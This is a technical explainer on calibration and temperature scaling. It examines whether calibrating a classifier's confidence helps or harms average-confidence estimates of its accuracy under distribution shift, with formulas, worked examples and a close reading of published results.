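# Does Calibrating a Model's Confidence Help or Harm Estimates of Its Accuracy on New Data?

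## Average confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Its accuracy is the fraction of inputs that it puts in the right class. Measuring accuracy requires labels, meaning the right answers, which developers normally have for some examples that they kept out of training. Once the classifier is in use, new inputs usually arrive without labels, and they may look different from the ones in training.

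A hospital that wants to run an existing X-ray classifier on its own patients needs a good estimate of the classifier's accuracy on its images before it can trust the results. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) open *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* with this example. The problem is worse for magnetic resonance scans. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that these scans are mostly non-quantitative and that acquisition protocols differ between hospitals, so it is often unclear whether a model still works at a new site, and the site may have no expert annotations to check it with.

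In other uses the labels do arrive, but late. Labels for a model that predicts tomorrow's share prices are available within a day, but for other models they take far longer or never arrive. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, say that practitioners have usually watched for changes in the inputs in the meantime, hoping that these track changes in accuracy. Often the inputs change without a matching change in accuracy, and the owner pays for retraining that the model did not need.

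Source data are the labelled examples on which developers trained and calibrated the model, such as X-rays from hospital A with the radiologists' diagnoses. Target data are the new, unlabelled inputs, such as X-rays from hospital B without diagnoses. In the usual set-up, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, the person estimating the model's accuracy on the target data has the model, some labelled source data not used in training, and the target inputs.

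### From logits to an estimate of accuracy

Neural classifiers output more than a bare class. For each input the last layer produces one number per class, and these numbers are the logits. They can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts cat, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.67. Raw confidence is this number with no correction after training.

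Average confidence (AC) is a model's mean confidence over a set of inputs, used as an estimate of its accuracy on that set. If the model assigns four images confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, AC is 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 75%. The method is appealing mainly because it doesn't require labels, a second model or extra data.

Average confidence estimates accuracy, and the argument over temperature scaling is also about accuracy, but accuracy is not always the measure a model's owner cares about. Li and colleagues note that a model can approach 100% accuracy on imbalanced data by assigning everything to the most common class, and a clinic may care more about how many diseased patients the model misses.

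### Calibration, and on which data

Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that a prediction with confidence 0.67 has a 67% chance of being right. Calibration is the name for the case where it does. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. Write $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

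$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. This probability is defined over a population of inputs, so calibration depends on which population is used. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) states that a classifier is calibrated with respect to a particular distribution of data, and that a change of distribution usually destroys calibration.

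If the model is calibrated on the target data, expected confidence equals accuracy there. The argument takes two lines:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\hat Y = Y) = E\big[\,P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P)\,\big]$$
$$= E[\hat P]$$

The first line groups the predictions by confidence and averages the probability of being correct over the confidence levels. The second substitutes the definition of calibration. Guillory and colleagues state the identity in passing. Kivimäki and colleagues prove it using Bayes' rule and add that, for a calibrated model, AC computed on a finite sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy that converges to the true accuracy as the sample grows.

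Accuracy on small batches is still noisy. If the predictions are independent and each is correct with probability equal to its confidence, then at confidence 0.8 the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for 100 predictions and 0.4 points for 10,000. An estimate that misses by three points on a batch of 100 is therefore no evidence of bad calibration.

Every expectation in the two lines is over the target. Developers have labels only for the source, so they check calibration there, but a model that is calibrated on the source may not be calibrated on the target. How calibration fails depends on the kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the source and target populations.

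In a concept shift, the label probabilities for a given input change. Hospital B might label certain faint shadows as pneumonia when hospital A does not. If the two hospitals had identical images, AC would be the same for both, but accuracy would differ. No method that uses only target inputs can detect this difference. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to identify an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only when assumptions about the shift determine the target's label probabilities. It follows that no single estimator works for every kind of shift.

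In a covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, while the label probabilities for a given input stay the same. Hospital B might have older patients, for example. Source calibration can still fail under this milder shift. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to both sharp and blurred X-rays, but is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones. If hospital A produces equal numbers of each, the model is right 80% of the time there and so is perfectly calibrated. If all of hospital B's images are blurred, accuracy there is 70% but AC is still 80%. The model gives both kinds of image the same confidence, so its calibration depended on hospital A's mix of them.

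*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the identity to safety classifiers, one verdict at a time. A small auxiliary model, called a probe, scores each verdict's chance of being correct, and the mean score over a window of recent traffic estimates how often that verdict is right. The paper warns that calibration is an assumption between refits of the probe, and that the identity supports the estimate "within calibration, not through drift".

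### Temperature scaling

Modern networks are often badly calibrated, and usually overconfident, even on data like their training data. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network, LeNet, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

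Guo and colleagues explain miscalibration by looking at what training minimises. This is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training NLL further by raising its confidence, and a large network has the capacity to do so. During part of one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse, so the network's probabilities got worse even as its classifications improved. Guo and colleagues also found that miscalibration grew with depth and width and with weaker regularisation, though they did not claim to have shown that these factors cause it.

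Temperature scaling (TS) is the correction they recommend. It divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat q = \max_k\, \text{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the cat, with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. As $T$ grows, the probabilities of all classes approach the same value. As $T$ approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1.

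Dividing by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest, so the predicted class is the same before and after. The accuracy is the same too, on source and target alike. Only the confidences move, and they all move in the same direction. To see why, rewrite the formula as

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)/T}}$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit. Raising $T$ increases every term in the sum except those for the top logit, which stay at 1. So the confidence falls for every input, unless all the logits are tied. Average confidence on any dataset therefore goes down when $T$ goes up. A temperature cannot make a model more confident about the easy inputs and less confident about the hard ones.

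Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimising the NLL on a held-out labelled validation set. They assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. The validation set is source data, so the fit uses no data from the target. Fitting $T$ is a one-dimensional convex problem that an ordinary solver finishes in about ten iterations.

Temperature scaling is simple, but it works very well on data of the same kind as the validation set. On CIFAR-100, it cut the ResNet's expected calibration error, defined in the next subsection, from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut the calibration error of a 161-layer DenseNet from 6.28% to 1.99%. Matrix scaling, a more general correction with thousands of parameters, overfitted the validation set and left the CIFAR-100 ResNet at 25.49%, worse than no correction. Temperature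 scaling did not help a classifier of Reuters news stories (0.85% before, 0.91% after), but that model had little calibration error to remove.

The temperature that minimises NLL can leave average confidence somewhat different from accuracy, even on the source data. Setting the derivative of the NLL with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives a condition on logits instead, which is that the average logit of the true class must equal the average of the logits weighted by their softmax probabilities. Li and colleagues instead pick the $T$ at which average confidence on the validation set matches accuracy there.

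### Expected calibration error and the error of the estimate

Perfect calibration does not occur in practice, so researchers need a measure of how far off a model is. The most common one is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. With $n$ predictions in all and $n_m$ of them in bin $m$,

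$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| above 0.8 | 50 | 0.94 | 42 | 0.84 | +0.10 |

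The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. The average confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.795 and the accuracy is 0.75. The confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, here +4.5 points; a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The estimation error of AC is the absolute value of this gap, 4.5 points. This is about half the ECE because underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two.

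If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the sum has a single term, the distance between overall average confidence and overall accuracy, which is 4.5 points. Gong and colleagues note that with one bin, ECE equals the estimation error of AC.

With more bins, ECE can only be equal or larger. Average confidence and accuracy are both weighted averages of their values in the bins, so

$$\big|\text{AC} - \text{acc}\big| = \Big|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big| = \text{ECE}$$

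The middle step is the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal unless some bins are overconfident and others are underconfident. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) subtracts each prediction's confidence from 1 if the prediction is right and from 0 if it is wrong. ECE is then the weighted sum of the absolute values of the bin averages of this difference, and AC's error is the absolute value of its overall average.

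The same cancelling happens inside bins, so ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that binned ECE never exceeds the ECE computed by treating every confidence level separately, and gives an example in which the true value is 1/2 but using two bins reduces it to almost zero. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019), the two agree only if the gaps between confidence and accuracy within each bin all have the same sign. Modern models give mostly high confidences, so the last few bins often get nearly all the weight, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kivimäki and colleagues used 20 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so comparing their ECE figures is risky. The estimation error of AC involves no bins, and it stays below the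 ECE however the bins are drawn.

Both sides of the bound refer to the same data. A low ECE on the source limits the error of AC on the source, where the owner has labels and doesn't need an estimate. A guarantee for the target would require the ECE on the target, which can't be computed without the missing labels.

Low ECE on the target means that AC is close to the true accuracy, but high ECE does not mean that AC is far from it, because errors in different bins may cancel. A correction can even improve calibration while making the estimate worse. If an adjustment left all three bins in the table overconfident by 6 points, ECE would fall from 8.5 points to 6, but the error of AC would rise from 4.5 points to 6.

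### Where the estimator came from

Kivimäki and colleagues credit AC to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), but the aim of that paper was to identify which individual predictions were wrong and which inputs came from outside the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence tends to be lower in both cases. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time.

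For that purpose, only the order of the scores matters. Hendrycks and Gimpel stated that the values themselves were poor. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 80%, and a classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident on average when its input was random noise. An average depends entirely on these values, so it seems an odd way to estimate accuracy. Others used it for that anyway, and the earliest such work that Li and colleagues list is by Elsahar and Gallé in 2019.

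Two studies disagree on whether temperature scaling helps, though one would expect it to because it corrects the level of confidence. Guillory and colleagues (2021) reported that average confidence estimated accuracy on new data better before temperature scaling than after, while Garg and colleagues (2022) reported the opposite. Both groups fitted the temperature on source data and tested the estimates on shifted data.

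## The 2021 experiment in which raw confidence came out ahead

Guillory and colleagues wanted to predict how far an image classifier's accuracy would fall on new data, and they proposed a method based on changes in average confidence. They compared it with two baselines, raw average confidence and average confidence after temperature scaling. Others later cited the comparison between these two baselines as evidence against calibration, although Guillory and colleagues had not set out to test temperature scaling.

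### The networks and the new data

Guillory and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as the source data and studied twelve networks trained on them. These were AlexNet, VGG-19, five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, a ResNeXt, a wide ResNet, and three networks whose training included heavily altered images. One of those three used the augmentation scheme AugMix, another used DeepAugment, and the third used both.

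They tested the networks on three kinds of target data. The first was six "natural" shifts, where the difference comes from how people collected the images. Three are versions of ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to repeat the collection of ImageNet's test photographs. The others are ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-Rendition (artistic depictions). The second was ImageNet-C, in which a program damages ordinary ImageNet photographs with effects such as blur, noise and fog. It has 19 corruptions, each at five intensities. The experimenters split the corruptions into groups of eleven and eight so that they could fit a method on one group and test it on the other. The third was ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong.

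Accuracy fell on all of these. Averaged over the networks, an estimate that assumed no change from ImageNet would have been wrong by 23 percentage points on the natural shifts, 33 on the corruptions and 87 on ImageNet-A.

### Difference of Confidences

The proposed method starts from the Difference of Confidences (DoC), which is the fall in average confidence between source and target:

$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_{\text{source}} - \text{AC}_{\text{target}}$$

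The simplest way to use it is to assume that accuracy falls by the same amount as confidence. Guillory and colleagues call this version DoC-Feat:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{target}} = \text{acc}_{\text{source}} - \text{DoC}$$

Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and 80% average confidence on the source, and 65% average confidence on the target. Average confidence is 15 points lower on the target, so DoC-Feat estimates the target accuracy at 61%. Raw average confidence would give an estimate of 65%.

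The full method allows accuracy and confidence to fall by different amounts. For each network, it fits a straight line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence, using labeled corrupted images. If accuracy on those images fell by 1.3 points for every point of confidence, the estimate in the example would be 56.5%. The paper calls this fitting step "calibration" too, so "calibrated over synthetic shifts" refers to the fitted line, not to temperature scaling. The name DOC can also confuse readers, because Garg and colleagues use it for the version without the fitted line.

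DoC-Feat is closely related to average confidence. Rearranging its formula gives

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{target}} = \text{AC}_{\text{target}} - (\text{AC}_{\text{source}} - \text{acc}_{\text{source}})$$

The term in brackets is the confidence gap on the source, so DoC-Feat is average confidence minus that gap. If $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the source and target gaps, raw average confidence has an error of $|g_T|$ and DoC-Feat has an error of $|g_T - g_S|$. The subtraction helps if the two gaps have the same sign and the source gap is less than twice the size of the target gap. Kivimäki and colleagues give a stricter condition, that the shift must make the model even more overconfident or underconfident, but the subtraction can help without it. For example, if overconfidence shrinks from 5 points on the source to 4 on the target, raw average confidence is off by 4 points and DoC-Feat by only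 1.

### The errors

The other methods in the comparison measure how far the target images are from the source images and use a linear fit to predict the fall in accuracy from that distance. Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compare the network's internal features on the two sets. Rotation prediction uses the accuracy of a small added model that predicts how an image has been rotated. Difference of entropies (DoE) works like DoC but replaces confidence with entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are.

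The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points. For methods that use a fitted line, the line was fitted on the group of eleven corruptions. The corruption column shows errors on the group of eight.

| Method | Fitted line | Natural shifts | Corruptions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy is unchanged | no | 23.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| Raw average confidence | no | 8.7 | 7.5 | 47.6 |
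| Average confidence after temperature scaling | no | not printed | not printed | not printed |
| DoC-Feat | no | 7.2 | 4.3 | 47.4 |
| DoC | yes | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.8 |
| DoE | yes | 7.5 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| MMD | yes | 10.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 |
| Fréchet distance | yes | 11.3 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Rotation prediction | yes | 11.5 | 9.4 | 66.5 |

The paper's results table gives raw average confidence an error of 8.7 points on the natural shifts, but its text gives 9.2. The 46% reduction in error that the paper claims for DoC is consistent only with 9.2. The table also lists 9.2 for raw average confidence on the eleven corruptions, so a copying error is possible. On the eight corruptions, the text gives 7.6 and the table gives 7.5. These discrepancies don't change the order of the methods on the natural shifts.

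On natural shifts, raw average confidence beat every method based on distances between images, even though it was uncorrected and several of those methods had learned from labelled corruptions. Its error was below 5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and on one version of ImageNet-V2, but it was far higher on the sketches and renditions, and raw confidence was hardly usable on ImageNet-A.

DoC improved on raw average confidence for every network except the one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. Guillory and colleagues suspect that the fitted line didn't suit this network, which responded differently to the corruptions because it had seen similar ones in training. Kivimäki and colleagues think it more likely that the network was better calibrated, since AugMix is known to reduce miscalibration, which would leave DoC little to correct. If so, good calibration helped average confidence, which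 is the reverse of the lesson usually drawn from the paper. But this is one network out of twelve, and we can't tell which explanation is right without knowing its calibration error.

### What the paper reports about temperature scaling

Guillory and colleagues also report average confidence after temperature scaling, which they label "AC TempScaling". Following Guo and colleagues, they fitted one temperature for each network on the ImageNet validation set. They show the results as bars in the charts but never discuss them in the text, and their results table includes every method except this one.

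The closest the paper comes to a finding on temperature scaling is a sentence about the natural shifts. Guillory and colleagues name DoC, DoC-Feat and DoE as the best methods and write that they "are also the only approaches to outperform the AC baseline". Temperature-scaled average confidence is not among the three, so it did not outperform raw average confidence (AC). This does not establish that temperature scaling did harm, because the two could have tied. The paper's uncertainty on the raw error, 1.9 points either way, is large enough to allow that. The sentence also describes an average over 72 combinations of network and dataset, and temperature scaling may have helped in many of them.

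On corrupted images, however, Guillory and colleagues write that most approaches beat raw average confidence and that rotation prediction was the "sole exception". Taken literally, this means that temperature scaling improved the estimates on those images.

On ImageNet-A, Guillory and colleagues report that DoC reduced the error, that DoE and DoC-Feat roughly matched raw average confidence, and that all other approaches significantly increased the error. It would be very odd if "all other approaches" included temperature scaling. Raw average confidence on ImageNet-A was already 47.6 points too high, so temperature scaling could only have increased the error by making the networks even more confident. It is hard to see how the same temperatures could have done that and also lowered confidence enough to help on the corruptions. More likely, Guillory and colleagues were thinking of the distance-based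 methods when they wrote these summaries and paid little attention to the temperature-scaling bar. If so, their sentence about natural shifts is also weak evidence, and the original claim rests on the height of a bar in a chart.

Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions temperature scaling, but a reader could easily assume it is among the many methods designed for predicting uncertainty that, according to the conclusion, "seem to fall short of simpler baselines".

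Kivimäki and colleagues give the stronger version of the claim. They read the 2021 paper as claiming that raw average confidence did better than temperature-scaled average confidence, "implying that calibration might be harmful", and they call this the most interesting part of the comparison. Researchers still calibrate despite this result. For example, the recent estimator by Li and colleagues adjusts the confidences before averaging them.

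### Why temperature scaling should have helped

The success of DoC-Feat is hard to reconcile with a failure of temperature scaling. DoC-Feat only subtracts the source gap from raw average confidence, and this reduced the error on the natural shifts from 8.7 points to 7.2. The subtraction would help only if the networks were mostly overconfident on both source and target, or underconfident on both. They were overconfident, since Guillory and colleagues note that the confidence-based estimates of accuracy on natural shifts were too optimistic at nearly every point. Temperature scaling also corrects overconfidence on the source. It lowers each confidence by a different amount, while DoC-Feat subtracts a single amount from the average, but both should move the estimate in the same direction.

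The published errors give a minimum for the overconfidence that temperature scaling could correct. For each network and dataset, the errors $|g_T|$ and $|g_T - g_S|$ can differ by at most the size of the source gap, $|g_S|$. On the eleven corruptions, raw average confidence had a mean error of 9.2 points and DoC-Feat had 5.8, so the source gaps must have averaged at least 3.4 points in size. A network overconfident by that much would normally get a temperature above 1, which would lower its average confidence on the target.

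Lowering an estimate that is too high makes it worse only if the drop is more than twice the original error. If average confidence is 9 points too high, calibration would have to lower it by more than 18 points, which is a lot for a correction fitted to a gap of a few points on the source data. Overshooting is more plausible on the datasets where raw average confidence was off by less than 5 points, but those contribute little to the overall error. Alternatively, some networks may have been underconfident on the source data and received temperatures below 1, which would have raised estimates that were already too high. The twelve networks differ enough in age and training for this to be possible.

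Later measurements on one of the same architectures favour temperature scaling, at least for corrupted images. Zou (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*, measured the ECE of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet-C. It was 6.1% with raw confidence and 2.5% after temperature scaling at the mildest intensity, and 15.5% and 7.7% at the most severe. The averages over the five intensities are 10.3% and 4.4%. Since the error of average confidence is never larger than ECE, the temperature-scaled estimate for this network was off by at most 4.4 points on average. The twelve networks in the 2021 experiment had mean errors of 7.5 and 9.2 points with raw confidence on the two groups of corruptions. Comparing one network with an average of twelve is loose, but the result agrees with the literal reading of the sentence about corruptions.

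The paper does not report the fitted temperatures, so readers cannot tell directly which networks became less confident and which became more confident. It also does not report any calibration errors, before or after scaling.

### Classes missing from the target data

Temperature scaling could have been at a disadvantage on some target datasets, because Guillory and colleagues fitted the temperature to a different confidence score from the one they averaged. These datasets contain only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. According to the paper, ImageNet-Vid-Robust covers 30, and the sketches and renditions cover 200. For such datasets, Guillory and colleagues defined confidence as the largest probability among the shared classes, but they fitted the temperature on the whole validation set, with all 1,000 classes.

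ImageNet-A, which also has 200 classes, gives an idea of how much this matters. Average confidence there was far too high for all the networks, so each network's error is the amount by which its confidence exceeded its accuracy. The difference between the errors of raw average confidence and DoC-Feat therefore equals the mean source gap on those classes, which is 47.6 minus 47.4, or 0.2 points. With all the classes included, the source gaps averaged at least 3.4 points in size. So the overconfidence that the temperature was meant to remove was, on average, almost absent from the source photographs when only these 200 classes were included. Part of the reason may be that these classes are better calibrated than the rest. Leaving classes out can also lower a confidence but never raise it, because the paper's formula doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

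This mismatch alone would not make temperature scaling harmful, because average confidence on ImageNet-A, the sketches and the renditions was still too high, and a lower value would have been closer to the truth. But temperature scaling could do harm if the probabilities really were not rescaled. Suppose an image has a logit of 4 for a class missing from the target dataset, and logits of 1 and 0 for two shared classes. The estimate uses the confidence in the first shared class, which is 0.05. A temperature of 2 moves probability from the missing class to the shared ones, raising that confidence to 0.16. With rescaling, it would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.62. So for images that a network puts in a missing class, a temperature above 1 can raise the estimate.

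How often this happened depends on how many images the networks assigned to missing classes, which the paper does not report. It could have affected only ImageNet-A and three of the six natural datasets. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C contain all 1,000 classes, so a temperature above 1 must lower average confidence on them.

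## When temperature scaling moves the estimate the wrong way

Temperature scaling can make an accuracy estimate worse even when the source and target contain the same classes. This mostly happens with models that are underconfident on the source data. Such a model gets a temperature below 1, which raises its average confidence on both source and target data. If its accuracy has dropped on the target, the estimate may go up when it should have gone down.

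### The temperature that gives the right estimate

Let $\text{AC}(T)$ be the average confidence on a fixed set of target inputs after dividing the logits by $T$. This average falls as $T$ rises. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes by almost any measure of spread. The fall in the largest probability is a special case of this result.

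With $K$ classes, $\text{AC}(T)$ falls steadily from 1 towards $1/K$. So if the true accuracy on the target is between $1/K$ and 1, exactly one temperature makes average confidence correct:

$$\text{AC}(T^*) = \text{acc}_{\text{target}}$$

This $T^*$ exists for any model that does better than chance on the target, however badly calibrated it is. It corrects only the average.

The same argument applies to source data. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) uses it to show that exactly one temperature makes average confidence match accuracy on the validation set. Li and colleagues fit their temperature this way. Clarté and colleagues compared this temperature with the usual NLL fit for eight combinations of image classifier and dataset. The two never differed by more than 0.14, and for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 they were 1.42 and 1.43.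 So the source-fitted temperature, $T_s$, is usually close to the value that would be right if the target were just like the source.

Calculating $T^*$ for the target requires knowing the accuracy there, which is what we want to estimate. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, tried to get around this for models that classify the nodes in a network, such as the users of a website. Bahi estimated the target accuracy by other means, then set the temperature so that average confidence matched the estimate, which means average confidence gave no new information about accuracy. On one dataset, the estimate was 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and the resulting temperature raised the ECE from 0.085 to 0.432.

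Still, $T^*$ helps us work out when raw confidence should estimate accuracy better than temperature-scaled confidence. Raw confidence corresponds to $T = 1$, so we can compare 1 and $T_s$ as guesses at $T^*$.

- If 1 and $T_s$ are both below $T^*$, both estimates are too high and the larger temperature gives the smaller error. Scaling helps if $T_s$ is above 1 and hurts if it is below 1.
- If 1 and $T_s$ are both above $T^*$, both estimates are too low and the smaller temperature gives the smaller error. Scaling helps if $T_s$ is below 1 and hurts if it is above 1.
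- If $T^*$ is between 1 and $T_s$, one estimate is too high and the other too low, and the winner depends on the sizes of the two errors.

A single rule covers all of these cases. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two estimates:

$$m = \frac{\text{AC}(1) + \text{AC}(T_s)}{2}$$

Raw confidence gives a closer estimate than scaled confidence when $T_s$ is below 1 and the true accuracy is below $m$, or when $T_s$ is above 1 and the true accuracy is above $m$. This holds even when accuracy is below $1/K$ and there is no $T^*$, because every temperature then gives an estimate that is too high.

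### A worked example

Consider a classifier with two classes. Half of its inputs are easy and get a raw confidence of 0.90. The other half are hard and get 0.60. With two classes, temperature scaling turns a confidence $p$ into

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}$$

On the source data, the model is right on 96% of the easy inputs with a confidence of 0.90, and on 64% of the hard ones with a confidence of 0.60, so it is underconfident on both. A temperature of 0.69 would raise its confidence on the easy inputs to 0.96, and a temperature of 0.70 would raise its confidence on the hard ones to 0.64. The fitted temperature is therefore about 0.7, which corrects both groups.

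Suppose the target is also half easy and half hard, and the accuracies are unchanged. True accuracy is 80%. Raw average confidence is 75% and scaled average confidence is 80%, so scaling removes the whole error. Scaling would also remove the whole error if only the mix of inputs changed. With 80% hard inputs, true accuracy and the scaled estimate would both be 70.4%, while the raw estimate would be 66%.

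Suppose instead that the mix is even but accuracy falls by 8 points in both groups, to 88% and 56%, while the model's confidences stay the same. The raw estimate is still 75% and the scaled estimate is still 80%, but true accuracy is 72%. The raw estimate is off by 3 points and the scaled one by 8. Here $T^*$ is about 1.22, which is above both 0.7 and 1 but closer to 1.

Raw confidence gave the better estimate because two errors partly offset each other. The model was 5 points underconfident on the source, and the shift moved it 8 points towards overconfidence, so it ended up 3 points overconfident. Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, which left the model 8 points overconfident after the shift. DoC-Feat, the 2021 method that subtracts the source gap from average confidence, would also have estimated 80%, since it removes the same 5 points.

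A second model has the same confidences but source accuracies of 81% and 57%, so it is overconfident, and its fitted temperature is about 1.5. After the same 8-point fall, its true accuracy is 61%. Its average confidence is 75% before scaling and 69% after, so scaling reduces the error from 14 points to 8. For this model, $T^*$ is about 2.8.

The table shows both models for several sizes of fall. All figures are in percentage points.

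| Fall in accuracy | Underconfident model: raw error | Underconfident model: scaled error | Overconfident model: raw error | Overconfident model: scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 15 |

For both models, the scaled error equals the fall in accuracy. Scaling brings the source gap to zero, so the only error left is the one that the shift adds. If $g_S$ is the raw gap on the source and $s$ is the amount that the shift adds to it, the errors are

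$$\text{raw: } |g_S + s| \qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } |s|$$

Raw confidence estimates accuracy better than temperature-scaled confidence if $g_S$ and $s$ have opposite signs and the magnitude of $g_S$ is less than twice that of $s$. For the underconfident model, $g_S$ is −5, so raw confidence is better when the shift adds more than 2.5 points. These formulas are exact here because the confidences are the same on source and target. On real data they are approximate, because a temperature rarely changes average confidence by exactly the same amount on two datasets.

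Raw confidence can be closer to the model's accuracy than scaled confidence and still be a poor estimate. When the underconfident model's accuracy falls by 15 points, the raw estimate is off by 10 points and the scaled estimate by 15. The raw estimate is accurate only when the fall is close to 5 points, the size of the original underconfidence.

Temperature scaling can also move the estimate the wrong way when a model is overconfident on the source and the shift makes it less so. If the second model's accuracy rose by 4 points on the target, to 73%, the raw estimate of 75% would be closer than the scaled estimate of 69%. Bahi derives a case like this for a simplified graph network. If connected nodes belong to the same class more often in the target than in the source, a model calibrated on the source becomes underconfident, because a given logit is better evidence on the target than it was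 on the source. This seems to be less common in image classification, where most of the measured shifts push models towards overconfidence.

### Evidence that underconfident models exist

The networks that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 were mostly overconfident, as were all eight that Clarté and colleagues tested. But Cox had already allowed for underconfidence in 1958, in a statistical test to which Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling. His test covered both probabilities that "vary too much" and ones that "do not vary enough".

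In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested several families of ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs and on the corrupted ones of ImageNet-C. For each dataset, they found the temperature that would have given the model the best level of confidence, a similar idea to $T^*$. Most models were slightly overconfident on ordinary photographs and became more so as the corruption got worse, so their best temperatures started above 1 and rose.

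The exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of classifiers trained partly on labels produced by another network. Its best temperature on ordinary photographs was below 1, so it was underconfident on them. Its ECE could fall as the corruption got worse. Minderer and colleagues attribute this to the family's underconfidence offsetting the general tendency of models to become overconfident under shift. They argue that such models are "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift" rather than better calibrated in general, and that they do worse when the shift is weak or absent. After temperature scaling on ordinary photographs, the family's ECE rose with the corruption, as it did for all the other models.

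Results from newer networks suggest that this was not an isolated case. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. On ImageNet-V2, the later attempt to collect similar photographs, the three recent networks' ECE before scaling was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

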